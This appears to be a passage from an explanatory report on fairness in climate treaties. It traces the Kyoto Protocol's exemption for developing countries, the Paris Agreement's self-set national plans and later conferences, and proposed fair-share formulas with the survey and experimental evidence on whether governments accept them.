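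The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank opposed to the treaty, argues in *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* that the United States never ratified Kyoto because the treaty violated the resolution. The exemption for developing countries made the treaty easier to reject, but removing it might not have been enough to secure ratification. The Senate had blocked Clinton's energy tax in 1993, when no treaty was at issue, and opponents could still have invoked the resolution's condition about economic harm. The United States had produced more than a third of Annex I's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, and without it the treaty came into force only in February 2005, after Russia ratified it.

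### Emissions from 1990 to 2012

The approximate figures below, in billions of tonnes, are based on Global Carbon Project data. They cover carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement but leave out international shipping and aviation.

| Countries | 1990 | 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Annex I countries | 15 | 14 | Down by less than a tenth |
| United States | 5.1 | 5.3 | Up slightly |
| European Union, including Britain | 4.5 | 3.7 | Down by about a sixth |
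| Russia, Ukraine and Belarus | 3.3 | 2.1 | Down by more than a third |
| All non-Annex I countries | 7 | 20 | Nearly tripled |
| China | 2.5 | 9.8 | Nearly quadrupled |
| Non-Annex I countries except China | 4.5 | 10 | More than doubled |

Emissions in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus fell by about as much as emissions in Annex I as a whole, and most of that drop happened before the Kyoto conference. Increases in countries such as the United States, Canada, Australia and Turkey roughly cancelled out the cuts in Europe. China alone accounted for more than half of the growth in world emissions.

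In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (2016), Igor Shishlov and colleagues found that all 36 countries that remained bound by Kyoto targets complied, although nine emitted more than their allowance and had to buy extra to cover the excess. It is harder to say how much of this was due to the treaty. In *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012), Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that a Kyoto target reduced a country's own emissions by about 7%, but they found no reduction once they counted the emissions from making its imports. This points to carbon leakage, which the senators had feared, though there is little other evidence of it.

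None of this shows that the exemption caused China's emissions to rise. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and built an export economy that ran on coal, and it was very unlikely to accept a target that prevented this. An obligation to slow emissions growth might have made some difference, but nobody knows what China would have agreed to.

### A list with no way off it

Nothing required a country that had grown rich to join Annex I, and no large developing economy ever did. A few small European countries joined, including Malta and Cyprus after they entered the EU, and Czechoslovakia's two successor states replaced it on the list.

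South Korea was exempt although it had joined the OECD a year before Kyoto, and by 2012 it emitted more per person than Japan. China, also exempt, had by then nearly reached the EU's emissions per person. Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa (2012), in *Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations*, compare incomes in Annex I and exempt countries, adjusted for local prices. Ukraine, the poorest Annex I country in their data, had an income of $6,830 per person, while exempt Qatar had $78,851. Qatar had the same exemption as Chad, which weakened the claim that the list was fair.

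A government had little reason to give up its exemption voluntarily, and those that offered met resistance. When Argentina and Kazakhstan proposed to take on targets in 1998, other developing countries feared they would be next and stopped them. Argentina could not take on a target without joining Annex I, and Castro and Kammerer (2021) point out in *The institutionalization of a cleavage* that joining might also have affected the aid it received. Turkey, by contrast, was already in Annex I because it belonged to the OECD, though it was much poorer than most members. At Kyoto, Azerbaijan and Pakistan proposed removing it, but the EU and Australia first wanted Turkey to show that it would accept some obligations.

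A rule requiring a country to accept a target once its emissions per person exceeded the world average could have prevented some of this. South Korea and the Gulf states would have had to accept targets in 1997 and China around 2006, while India would still be exempt today. Because China would have been exempt at Kyoto, the rule would not have met the Senate's condition, but American negotiators could have pointed to the level at which China's exemption would end. Governments would have argued over the threshold, and a country just below it would have had a reason to stay there.

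### Whether the list itself divided countries

Rich and poor countries would probably have disagreed about emissions under any treaty. Castro and colleagues tested whether the list added to the disagreement. They went through the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's reports on about 90 days of talks between December 2007 and December 2009 and recorded each time one country publicly supported another. For example, they counted a report that Japan had supported an EU proposal as one statement of support for the EU.

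The researchers did this for nine frequent speakers, among them the EU, the United States, Russia, China and India, and calculated how often each of 173 other countries and coalitions supported them. They then compared Annex I countries with the rest, adjusting for differences such as income, emissions and vulnerability to climate change. In seven of the nine cases, being on the list still made a statistically significant difference. Compared with other countries, Annex I countries supported about 4 percentage points more of Russia's statements and about half a point less of China's and India's. That half point is a large difference because the average country supported less than 1% of China's or India's statements.

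Such adjustments can mislead when the countries being compared have little in common, as with Switzerland and Mali. The researchers therefore also compared each Annex I country with the five most similar countries outside the list, and each country outside the list with the five most similar Annex I countries. The estimated effects were larger, but only some remained statistically significant, including those for Russia, India and the small island state of Tuvalu. Only seven or eight Annex I countries had close enough matches to be included. The study makes it likely that the list had some effect but does not show how large.

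Castro and Kammerer later coded 62,097 instances of agreement or opposition in the talks from 1995 to 2013. Two exempt countries, or two non-exempt ones, were 7 to 27% more likely to cooperate than a mixed pair, depending on the group and the topic. This cooperation did not strengthen over the years, as it should have if the list had created a shared identity. Exempt countries agreed with each other most on emissions cuts, where they had an exemption to protect.

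The main alternative explanation is that developing countries had been negotiating together in the G77 long before the list existed. When the researchers adjusted for G77 membership, the effect weakened but did not disappear. This result strengthens the case for a graduation rule, which would set when exemptions end. Castro and colleagues had suggested such a rule in case the exemption was what held the group together. If it was, the rule would probably do more good than more meetings between developed and developing countries.

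### Whether rich countries went first

Supporters of the exemption argued that poor countries would not believe in the danger, or in rich countries' good faith, until rich countries had cut their own emissions. Michael Zammit Cutajar, who headed the convention's secretariat, told the Kyoto conference that those who "have already built their strength" must lead. Tanzania's delegate, speaking for the G77 and China, added that emissions take time to have effects, so Annex I countries had to take the first steps. Going first would also be evidence against the charge that rich countries wanted to keep poor countries from developing.

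By this standard the record was poor even before Kyoto. In a 1996 declaration that Morrissey reprints, ministers acknowledged that many Annex I countries needed "additional efforts" to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. American carbon dioxide emissions rose by about a sixth over the decade. The results under Kyoto were mixed. The fifteen countries that made up the EU in 1997 had promised an 8% cut, and their emissions in 2008–12 averaged almost 12% below their starting level, helped by Britain's switch from coal to gas and the closure of old East German factories. Canada had promised a 6% cut but was more than 15% above its 1990 level when it announced its withdrawal in December 2011.

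Developing countries could therefore say, with good reason, that the largest rich emitter had not gone first, and American senators that they had refused because China was exempt. This stand-off makes it hard to know whether developing countries would have followed if the rich ones had led. While the United States remained outside Kyoto, China set a target in 2006 to use 20% less energy per unit of output by 2010, and several other developing countries announced voluntary plans around the 2009 Copenhagen conference. But China's target had much to do with fuel imports and energy shortages at home, so it is weak evidence that Europe's example persuaded anyone.

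Going first had a clearer effect on the price of technology. From 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices for solar power, which electricity customers paid for through their bills. These guarantees, together with subsidies in Spain, Italy and Japan, created a market large enough for manufacturers, increasingly Chinese ones, to build bigger factories, and the price of panels fell by roughly 80% between 2008 and 2012. Kyoto did not require any of these countries to subsidise solar power, but their spending made it cheaper for exempt countries to limit their emissions later.

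## Letting each country set its own commitment under the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and no other government can reject it. Under the earlier Kyoto Protocol, negotiators had bargained over each rich country's target and exempted all other countries from targets. Countries began moving away from that approach at a failed conference in Copenhagen in December 2009.

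### Copenhagen

Governments went to Copenhagen to agree on what would follow Kyoto's first targets, which were due to end in 2012. On the second day the Guardian published a draft that Denmark, the host, had shared with only a few governments. The newspaper had also obtained an analysis by developing countries, which found that the draft would let people in rich countries emit 2.67 tonnes each in 2050 and people in poor countries 1.44. The leak deepened the suspicion that rich countries were writing the rules in private.

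On the last day, leaders argued about a proposal to halve world emissions by 2050, with rich countries cutting theirs by 80%. Mark Lynas, a British writer advising the Maldives, was in the room. He wrote in the Guardian that China insisted on deleting even the rich countries' own target, which infuriated the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. Lynas accused China of wrecking the deal, but China had a reason to object, because the two targets together implied a limit on developing countries' emissions. If rich and poor countries each emitted 20 billion tonnes in the base year, halving the total would leave 20 billion. Rich countries would use 4 billion of that after cutting by 80%. Developing countries would then have 16 billion, a fifth less than before, for a much larger population.

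President Obama then agreed a short accord with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Attached were two blank tables, one for rich countries' 2020 emissions targets and one for whatever actions developing countries chose to take. Several governments, including those of Sudan, Bolivia and Tuvalu, rejected the accord, so the conference took note of it instead of adopting it. More than 80 countries filled in the tables anyway. The United States offered a 17% cut from 2005 levels, while China and India offered to emit less per unit of economic output. The accord still divided countries into two groups, but they did not negotiate the numbers.

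### Durban, Warsaw and Beijing

In Durban in 2011, governments decided to negotiate a new agreement by 2015 that would be "applicable to all Parties". The decision did not mention equity or common but differentiated responsibilities. The chief American negotiator, Todd Stern, had reportedly said that if equity was in, the United States was out.

India resisted longest. Its environment minister, Jayanthi Natarajan, refused to write what she called a blank cheque that could sign away the livelihoods of 1.2 billion people. She and the EU's commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, settled the dispute in a huddle on the conference floor, with wording that left open whether the result would be a treaty or "an agreed outcome with legal force". Making the result "applicable to all" countries met the complaint American senators had made in 1997, but it did not mean they would all have the same duties. Two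 years later in Warsaw, a draft invited every country to prepare "commitments". China and India objected, and governments changed the word to "contributions".

In November 2014 Obama and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, announced their climate plans in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions by 26 to 28% from 2005 levels by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would stop rising around 2030. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, complained that China would have to do nothing for 16 years. The two presidents also said that the new agreement should reflect common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, "in light of different national circumstances". The climate conference in Lima adopted the phrase within weeks. China and the United States later disagreed about whether the phrase made the old categories flexible.

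### What the Paris Agreement requires of whom

Article 2.2 of the Paris Agreement repeats the Beijing formula almost word for word. It says the agreement "will be implemented" in a way that takes account of equity and of countries' differing responsibilities, which expresses an expectation, not a duty. The agreement uses the terms "developed" and "developing" without defining them or listing the countries they cover. How differently it treats the two groups depends on the subject.

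| Subject | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| National plan | Must submit one every five years | The same, though the poorest countries and small islands may submit something simpler |
| Type of target | Should cut total emissions across the whole economy | Should do more over time, and are encouraged to move towards economy-wide targets |
| Reporting | Must follow the full rules | May use easier rules if they lack capacity |
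| Money | Must provide it | May provide it voluntarily |

Each country must prepare a plan and take domestic measures aimed at achieving it, but missing its target does not break the agreement. Article 4.3 says that each plan will go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". A committee can take up the case of a government that submits no plan, but it can't punish anyone or judge whether a plan is too weak.

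The final draft of Article 4.4 stated that developed countries "shall" have economy-wide targets, while developing countries only "should" do more. The American secretary of state, John Kerry, told his French hosts that the United States could not join on those terms. A binding duty to have a target would have given senators strong grounds to demand a vote, which Obama would almost certainly have lost. After a delay, an official read out the change from "shall" to "should" in a list of minor corrections. Nicaragua objected only after the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, had declared the agreement adopted.

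After this correction, no country, rich or poor, was legally bound to reach any level of emissions. The Senate's resistance helped shape the agreement, though the Senate never voted on it. Obama brought the United States in on his own authority in September 2016. The agreement came into force that November, less than a year after it was adopted in Paris, while the Kyoto Protocol had taken more than seven years.

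### How a government writes its own limit

Governments measure their targets in different ways. The EU promises to cut its total emissions from their 1990 level. India promised in 2022 to reduce its emissions per unit of economic output by 45% between 2005 and 2030, so the faster its economy grows, the more it can emit. If its economy is four times as large in 2030 as in 2005, its emissions can be 2.2 times as large (4 × 0.55).

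Indonesia's 2022 plan starts from a forecast that the country would emit about 2.9 billion tonnes in 2030 if it did nothing. It promised to emit 32% less than that on its own, or about 2 billion tonnes, and 43% less with foreign help, or about 1.6 billion. The second promise ties action to support, much as the 1992 convention did, but here the government itself says how much further it would cut emissions with that support. The government also made the forecast, and a higher forecast would have made the same emissions look like a bigger cut.

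Because each country sets its own commitment, most of the claim that the Paris Agreement itself sacrifices growth falls away. A government that considers a gas plant essential can allow for it in its plan. The remaining complaints about lost growth mostly concern measures outside the agreement, such as lenders' refusal to finance gas and the EU's carbon border charge.

The fairness claim is weaker, because a rich country can also choose a target that requires little of it. The International Court of Justice said in its 2025 opinion that governments have limited discretion over their plans, but no institution routinely checks those plans against the court's standard of effort. A poor country that thinks a rich one has promised too little therefore has few options beyond complaining.

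### Reports and five-yearly reviews

Every two years, governments have to report their emissions and progress. A developing country that lacks the staff or data can report three greenhouse gases instead of seven, and can begin its yearly figures in 2020 instead of 1990. The country decides whether it needs the easier rules, and reviewers may not challenge that decision, but it has to explain the problem and estimate when it will catch up. This works like the extra ten years that the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries, except that each country sets its own end date.

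Every five years, a "global stocktake" assesses the world's progress without grading individual countries. The first ended in Dubai in 2023, and governments were supposed to use its findings in the plans due in 2025. The designers hoped that publicity and pressure from other governments would lead each country to promise more in every round.

An experiment gives some reason to doubt this. In *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups play a game in which contributing money reduced the risk of a shared loss. Players first announced what they would give, and some groups then reviewed one another's pledges and contributions. The reviews affected what people promised more than what they gave, and any increase in giving was small. Governments face pressures that students in a laboratory don't, such as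 those from voters and courts at home, but these can lower ambition as well as raise it.

The agreement has done better at getting commitments from countries that Kyoto exempted. South Korea, one of those countries, has promised to emit 40% less in 2030 than in 2018. In 2025 China set its first target for total emissions, a cut of 7 to 10% from their peak by 2035. It did not say how high the peak would be, and the cut is small compared with what the EU promises, but no large developing economy had accepted a target of this kind under Kyoto. China set its target without having to join a list of rich countries or accept a number that others had chosen.

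### India and the demand for net zero by 2050

India defended the principle throughout these negotiations. As the Paris conference opened, Prime Minister Narendra Modi wrote in the Financial Times that the lifestyles of a few must not crowd out opportunities for people "still on the first steps of the development ladder". His negotiators wanted every part of the agreement to distinguish between developed and developing countries. They got this in some parts, along with a mention of "climate justice" in the preamble.

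The next major dispute was over when countries should reach net zero, the point at which people remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they release. Under the Paris Agreement, the world should reach it in the second half of the century, "on the basis of equity". Before the 2021 conference in Glasgow, rich countries and the UN's leaders urged every country to get there by 2050. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, a bloc that includes China, India, Bolivia and Saudi Arabia, replied in October that this changed what had been agreed in Paris. They called a universal 2050 date "anti-equity" and said that rich countries should get to zero much sooner.

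A shared date for reaching zero emissions favours countries with high emissions per person. An average American emits about 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and an average Indian about 2. If both fall in a straight line to zero between 2025 and 2050, the American emits another 175 tonnes and the Indian 25. Even if the Indian's emissions rise to 3 tonnes a year by 2040 and reach zero only in 2070, they total about 83 tonnes, less than half the American's.

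India's argument from low emissions doesn't give every member of the bloc a claim to a later date, since Saudi Arabia emits more per person than the United States. If some countries reach zero in 2070, the world can get there by 2050 only if others remove much more carbon dioxide than they emit, and few rich countries plan to do that on the scale required. A later date for India may be fair, but it will mean more warming for everyone, including India, unless rich countries move faster.

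At Glasgow, Modi announced that India would reach net-zero emissions by 2070. China had already chosen 2060, and Saudi Arabia had chosen the same year a week before the conference. At the end of the conference, India's environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, proposed with China's support that countries be called on to "phase down" coal power instead of "phase out". He argued that developing countries were entitled to a fair share of the remaining emissions. Small island states, which are also developing countries, protested but accepted the change to save the deal.

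### The latest plans and the warming they imply

UNEP, the UN's environment programme, added up the newest national plans in October 2026. Around two-thirds of countries had submitted one, according to its summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The cuts below are in world greenhouse gas emissions, compared with 2025.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| What the new plans would deliver in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
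| What a path to below 2°C requires | 11% | 24% |
| What the smallest remaining overshoot of 1.5°C requires | 18% | 45% |

It is too late to keep warming below 1.5°C throughout the century. In the last row's scenario, temperatures peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and have an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That would also require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and nobody has shown that removal on that scale is possible.

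UNEP expects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if governments carry out their plans in full, and 2.8°C under current policies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action*. Climate Action Tracker, a group of researchers who assess governments' policies, gives almost the same figures, 2.6 and 2.7°C, in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). The researchers found that the 2035 targets had not improved the outlook. If governments also met their long-term net-zero promises, warming would be 1.9°C.

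UNEP had projected 3 to 3.5°C of warming when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, so the outlook has since improved. It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the agreement, because solar and wind power spread faster than even optimists had forecast. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion, according to Desdemona Despair's reprint.

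The gap between the plans and the goal is a predictable result of letting governments choose. Each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with the rest of the world, so each has a reason to promise less than it wants others to. Kyoto's negotiated targets did not solve this problem either, since the United States stayed out and Canada left.

### The American withdrawals

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined three months later. Trump began a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the withdrawal would add about 0.1°C of warming. Climate Action Tracker estimated 0.06 to 0.07°C by removing America's 2035 and net-zero targets from its projections. Both estimates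 reflect the loss of the targets, but the country's actual emissions depend more on its policies than on its membership.

In January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the 1992 convention. Withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice, so the country remained a member throughout 2026. Leaving the convention would matter more in the long run than leaving only the Paris Agreement, because a country must belong to the convention to belong to the agreement. A later president would have to rejoin both, and American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 approval of the convention would still be enough.

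The American withdrawals support the fairness claim but weaken the motive claim. Developing countries have an obvious grievance when the country with the largest cumulative emissions promises nothing. But a government that wanted to use climate limits to hold back its competitors would be unlikely to abandon those limits and encourage other countries to buy its oil and gas. The American case suggests that rich countries' reluctance to bear costs is a bigger obstacle than any plan to keep others poor, as it already seemed to be before Stockholm.

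### Belém and Antalya

Neither of the last two conferences changed the Paris Agreement's terms on who should do what. At Belém in November 2025, dozens of countries wanted a plan for moving away from fossil fuels. According to Carbon Brief's *COP30*, they settled for voluntary "roadmaps" outside the formal UN process. The compromise came from the conference's president, André Corrêa do Lago, the diplomat who wrote the history of Brazil's part in the Stockholm conference.

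A dispute over fossil fuels, partly about this roadmap, blocked the main decision at Antalya a year later. Chatterjee and Kung report that the Like-Minded, Arab and African groups refused to include the roadmap in the text, partly because it was voluntary and had never had everyone's consent. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) explains that the abandoned text included a goal of meeting 35% of the world's final energy use with electricity by 2035. Around 80 countries signed up to that goal anyway, according to Carbon Brief. Countries now choose which joint efforts to enter as well as how much to promise.

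Developing countries have set their own targets for a decade, but they still ask who caused climate change. India's position was much the same as in 1992. Its opening statement reaffirmed equity and common but differentiated responsibilities, according to Governance Now's *India reaffirms commitment to climate multilateralism* (2026), and Yadav told the conference that the Global South could not bear the burden of historical emissions (Hindustan Times' *Global South cannot bear burden of historical emissions* (2026)).

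Governments also argued over whether anyone should be able to compare their plans. *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions* (Chatterjee, 2026), a Third World Network bulletin, describes the dispute. The EU, Britain and several other rich countries wanted future plans to contain figures that others could add up and compare, as did the small island states and the group of least developed countries. China, speaking for the Like-Minded group, called such comparisons "intrusive" and said the discussion should not become a lesson in how to write a plan. The African and Arab groups also saw no need for new rules.

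A similar dispute ended talks on extending a programme for discussing emissions cuts. Under the draft, the programme would have taken the global stocktake into account "as appropriate", while respecting each country's right to set its own plan. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *Failure to agree on continuation of Mitigation Work Programme* that the Like-Minded group asked to delete the paragraph, but Russia, one of the industrialised countries in Annex I, opposed the whole decision. Both matters go automatically to the next conference.

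The poorest and most exposed countries support comparing plans, which makes it harder to dismiss the idea as a rich countries' scheme. The Like-Minded group's refusal also hurts its own members, because without comparable plans it is harder to show that a rich country is doing less than it should. China said that the International Court's opinion went far beyond the Paris Agreement, even though that opinion makes a country's past emissions part of the standard for judging its plan. Egypt's delegate gave the best reason for caution, saying that no one could ask for plans in line with 1.5°C without first working out each country's fair share, based on its historical responsibility.

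## Fair-share formulas and whether people accept them

Since about 1990, researchers and governments have proposed ways to work out each country's fair share, as Egypt's delegate wanted. Some formulas divide up the right to emit, while others divide the cost of cutting emissions. No climate treaty has adopted any of them.

### Equal emissions per person

The simplest formula gives each country a share of the world's allowed emissions equal to its share of the world's population. By recent estimates, people can release roughly 1,050 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2026 onwards and still have an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Divided among 8.2 billion people, that is about 128 tonnes each. At 2023 rates, the average American would use up that share in nine years, the average Chinese person in 15, the average EU citizen in 23 and the average Indian in more than 60.

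A country that ran out of allowances would have to buy more from one that had some left, much as Agarwal and Narain proposed in 1991. The payments could be large. In *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2009) used an energy model to estimate the cost of a 15% cut in the carbon emissions expected for 2020. If allowances were divided equally per person, the cut would cost the United States 0.69% of its national income, while the G77 and China would gain 0.42% by selling allowances. If every country instead cut its emissions by the same percentage, the United States would lose 0.07% and the G77 and China 0.04%.

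Dividing only the remaining carbon budget ignores who used the rest. Kartha, Athanasiou and Baer (2012), in *The North-South divide, equity and development*, point out that when Agarwal and Narain wrote, countries had used less than a third of the budget for fossil emissions under a 2°C limit. They used the next third in barely 30 years. Many people in developing countries therefore began asking for an equal share of the whole budget, counted from 1850. By that measure, rich countries would exceed their share by about 700 billion tonnes even if they cut their emissions by 90% by 2050. Countries can't give back what they have already used, so in practice this version becomes a claim to money and technology.

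### Contraction and convergence

In the 1990s Aubrey Meyer, a musician who had helped found the Global Commons Institute in London, proposed moving to equal shares gradually. World emissions would fall every year, which he called contraction. Meanwhile each country's share would move from its present share of emissions to its share of population by an agreed date, which he called convergence. In a simple version:

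Country's share = (1 − c) × its share of current emissions + c × its share of population

Here c rises from 0 at the start to 1 on the convergence date. Suppose c has reached 0.5 and world emissions have halved by then, from 38 to 19 billion tonnes a year. The United States, with 13% of emissions and 4% of the population, would get 8.5% of the total, or 1.6 billion tonnes, compared with the about 4.9 billion it emits now. India, with 8% of emissions and 18% of the population, would get 13%, or 2.5 billion tonnes, which is less than the 3 billion it already emits.

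Immediate equal shares would give India 3.4 billion tonnes, so the gradual approach favours countries that emit a lot today. But even 3.4 billion leaves India little room to grow by burning coal. When the world total is small enough, a fair division does little to answer the loss claim, unless selling allowances or cheap clean energy makes up the difference.

The idea had some influence on leaders. In 2007 Angela Merkel proposed that emissions per person should converge in the long run, and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, promised that India's would never exceed those of rich countries. The promise did little to constrain India, since its emissions per person were a small fraction of those of rich countries.

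### Brazil's formula

Brazil's 1997 proposal would have set rich countries' targets by how much each had warmed the planet. The calculation uses a country's past emissions to estimate how much of each gas is still in the air and how much warming those emissions have caused by a given year. The country's share of the warming then becomes its share of the required cut. Britain burned coal on a large scale long before Japan did, so its share of the cut would have been larger than its share of emissions in 1990.

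Brazil meant the formula only for Annex I countries, so Brazil itself would have had no target. The formula would suit Brazil less well if it applied to every country. Matthew Jones and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the United States had caused about 17% of the warming from the three main greenhouse gases since 1850, China 12%, and India and Brazil about 5% each. Brazil has less than 3% of the world's people, and much of its contribution comes from clearing forests. Scientists can estimate how much warming a tonne of methane causes, but they can't settle whether emissions from clearing forests should count or which year to start from.

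### The responsibility and capacity index

Kartha and colleagues, who worked at the Stockholm Environment Institute and a small think tank called EcoEquity, wanted a formula that protected poor people's right to develop. They called it Greenhouse Development Rights, and it divides the cost of climate action, however large that cost turns out to be. Each country's share is a weighted sum:

Share = w × (country's responsibility ÷ world total) + (1 − w) × (country's capacity ÷ world total)

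- Responsibility is the country's cumulative emissions since a chosen start year, leaving out those from the consumption of people below a "development threshold" and from the same basic consumption by everyone else.
- Capacity is the country's income, leaving out everything that people earn up to that threshold.
- The weight, w, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much responsibility counts compared with capacity.

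Kartha and colleagues used 1990 as the start year, a weight of 0.5, and a threshold of $8,500 a year in 2010, adjusted for local prices. The threshold was 25% above the income at which malnutrition, high infant mortality and poor schooling start to become uncommon. In any country, someone earning $10,000 adds $1,500 to national capacity, someone earning $60,000 adds $51,500, and someone earning $5,000 adds nothing. About 70% of the world's people were below the threshold, and they had caused about 15% of cumulative emissions.

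The threshold greatly reduces India's share of the bill. By the figures Kartha and colleagues used, India had nearly 3% of global income in 2010 but only 0.2% of global capacity, and would have paid 0.3% of the bill. The United States would have paid 29%, the European Union 26% and China 5%.

These shares change as countries grow, so governments don't have to negotiate over which countries leave which list. Kartha and colleagues expected China's share to reach 12% in 2020 and almost 22% in 2030, and India's to reach 2.8% in 2030. Singapore and South Korea, exempt under Kyoto, would each owe an amount based on their own incomes and emissions.

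Kartha and colleagues argued that counting emissions only from 1990 is less generous to countries that industrialised early than it may look, because much of what those countries gained from older emissions survives as wealth, such as the American railways, and so already counts as capacity. The 1990 start date also avoids an argument over whether people in 1900 should have known that their emissions would do harm.

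### How far the start year and the weight change the answer

The table below uses a simpler version of the index, with no threshold. Responsibility is a country's share of fossil carbon dioxide emissions up to 2023, from the Global Carbon Project, and capacity is its share of world income in 2023 at market exchange rates, from the World Bank. For example, China has produced about 23% of emissions since 1990 and earns about 17% of world income, so with equal weights its fair share is 0.5 × 23% + 0.5 × 17%, or 20%.

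| Weight and start year | United States | European Union | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity only (w = 0) | 26% | 17% | 17% | 3% |
| Equal weights (w = 0.5), from 1750 | 25% | 17% | 16% | 3% |
| Equal weights (w = 0.5), from 1990 | 22% | 14% | 20% | 4% |
| Responsibility only (w = 1), from 1750 | 24% | 17% | 15% | 3–4% |
| Responsibility only (w = 1), from 1990 | 18% | 11% | 23% | 5% |

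If the bill were $1 trillion, China would owe between $150 billion and $230 billion, and the United States between $180 billion and $260 billion. The weight given to past emissions relative to present income hardly matters if emissions are counted from 1750, because these countries' shares of the two are close. It matters much more if the count starts in 1990. India's share never exceeds about 5%, and a development threshold would reduce it further. The dispute over which formula to use is therefore mainly between China and the rich countries.

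The choice of end date can matter as much as the choice of start date. In the data that Lange and colleagues used, the G77 and China accounted for 26% of carbon emissions between 1860 and 2020, but 49% of those projected for 2020 alone. A government could cite either figure as the basis for making polluters pay.

The formulas agree more on who has to cut emissions first. *Climate change mitigation negotiations, with an emphasis on options for developing countries* (Winkler 2008) reprints a comparison by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change of several formulas, including contraction and convergence. Under the strictest target in the comparison, industrialised countries had to cut their emissions by 25 to 40% between 1990 and 2020. Emissions in Latin America, the Middle East and much of Asia also had to be well below the level expected without climate policy. The comparison left out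 extreme cases in which one group made all the cuts.

### Whether governments choose the rule that suits them

When several formulas are defensible, each government can defend the one that costs it least. In 2004 Lange and colleagues emailed about 1,500 people involved in climate policy, of whom 230 took part. Most came from developing countries or the EU, and about 18% had been negotiators at a climate conference. Respondents said how strongly they expected each of four parties to support four rules over the next 20 years. The researchers then compared the answers with what each rule would cost.

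| Party | Cheapest rule | Rule that most respondents expected it to support |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Pay in proportion to emissions | Pay in proportion to emissions (78%) |
| Russia | Equal percentage cuts | Equal percentage cuts (54%) |
| United States | Pay in proportion to income | Equal percentage cuts (61%) |
| G77 and China | Equal emissions per person | Pay in proportion to income (66%) |

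Across all four rules, respondents expected less support from the EU, Russia and the United States for rules that would cost them more. Expected support from the G77 and China had no clear link to cost, possibly because the group's members have very different prospects, so a rule that is expensive for China may be cheap for Malawi. The American exception is easier to explain. Paying by income was the cheapest rule for the United States only because of the model's assumption that developing countries would be much richer by 2020.

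The survey recorded what insiders expected governments to support, which may differ from what governments actually supported. If respondents already believed that governments follow their interests, their guesses alone could have produced much of this pattern.

Insiders were less divided about their own preferences. An earlier analysis of the same survey, *On the Importance of Equity in International Climate Policy* (2006), found that the most widely accepted approach was to make polluters pay, combined with a rule that protects poor countries. *Negotiating Weights for Burden Sharing Rules Among Heterogeneous Parties* (Kesternich, Löschel and Ziegler, 2014) surveyed delegates to the climate talks and found that a broad majority favoured mixing several rules. It suggested that negotiators might make more progress by discussing needs than blame. An index that combines responsibility with capacity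 fits the delegates' preference for a mix, though they would still have to agree on how much weight to give each.

### A climate game with rich and poor players

Alessandro Tavoni, Astrid Dannenberg and colleagues tested in 2011 whether inequality makes cooperation harder. They had 240 students in Germany play a game in groups of six. Each player started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended with less than €120, there was a 50% chance that everyone would lose whatever they had kept.

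In the unequal version, a computer made the choices in the first three rounds. Three players gave €4 each round and had €28 left, while the other three gave nothing and still had €40. The fund then held €36 and needed another €84. For everyone to finish with €20, each rich player had to give €20 and each poor player €8. This is a reasonable imitation of the climate talks, since the rich players owed their advantage to having contributed nothing so far.

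Five of the ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of the ten unequal groups did. When players could announce what they planned to give, seven equal groups and six unequal groups reached it. In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich players offset much of their head start by giving more. Manfred Milinski and colleagues found in a similar game that rich players covered what poor ones failed to give, provided there was an intermediate target.

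With only ten groups in each version, chance could explain a difference between five successes and two. Still, the results suggest that inequality is a smaller obstacle when people can say in advance what they will do, which gives some support to the national plans under the Paris Agreement. But the students knew that a computer had made some players rich, so they had no reason to resent the rich players or question their motives.

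### What American and Chinese citizens preferred

In late 2009, as governments met in Copenhagen, Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues surveyed 909 Americans online and 1,264 people in four Chinese cities for *A Fair Share* (2010). They asked respondents to assume that the world had agreed to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 60%. Respondents then made four choices, each between two options that combined a rule for sharing the cost with a yearly bill for their own household, from about $160 to $340. The survey also showed them how much of the total cost different groups of countries would pay under each rule.

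| Rule for sharing the cost | Share paid by the United States and similar countries | Share paid by China and similar countries |
|---|---|---|
| Current emissions | 42% | 40% |
| Income | 47% | 29% |
| Equal right to emit per person | 55% | 38% |
| Historical emissions | 67% | 18% |

The Americans liked the current emissions rule best. The Chinese liked it least and preferred a rule based on historical emissions. Each group chose the rule that was cheapest for its own country, and the Chinese held their preferences more strongly. Carlsson and colleagues concluded that negotiations over a rule would be difficult and slow.

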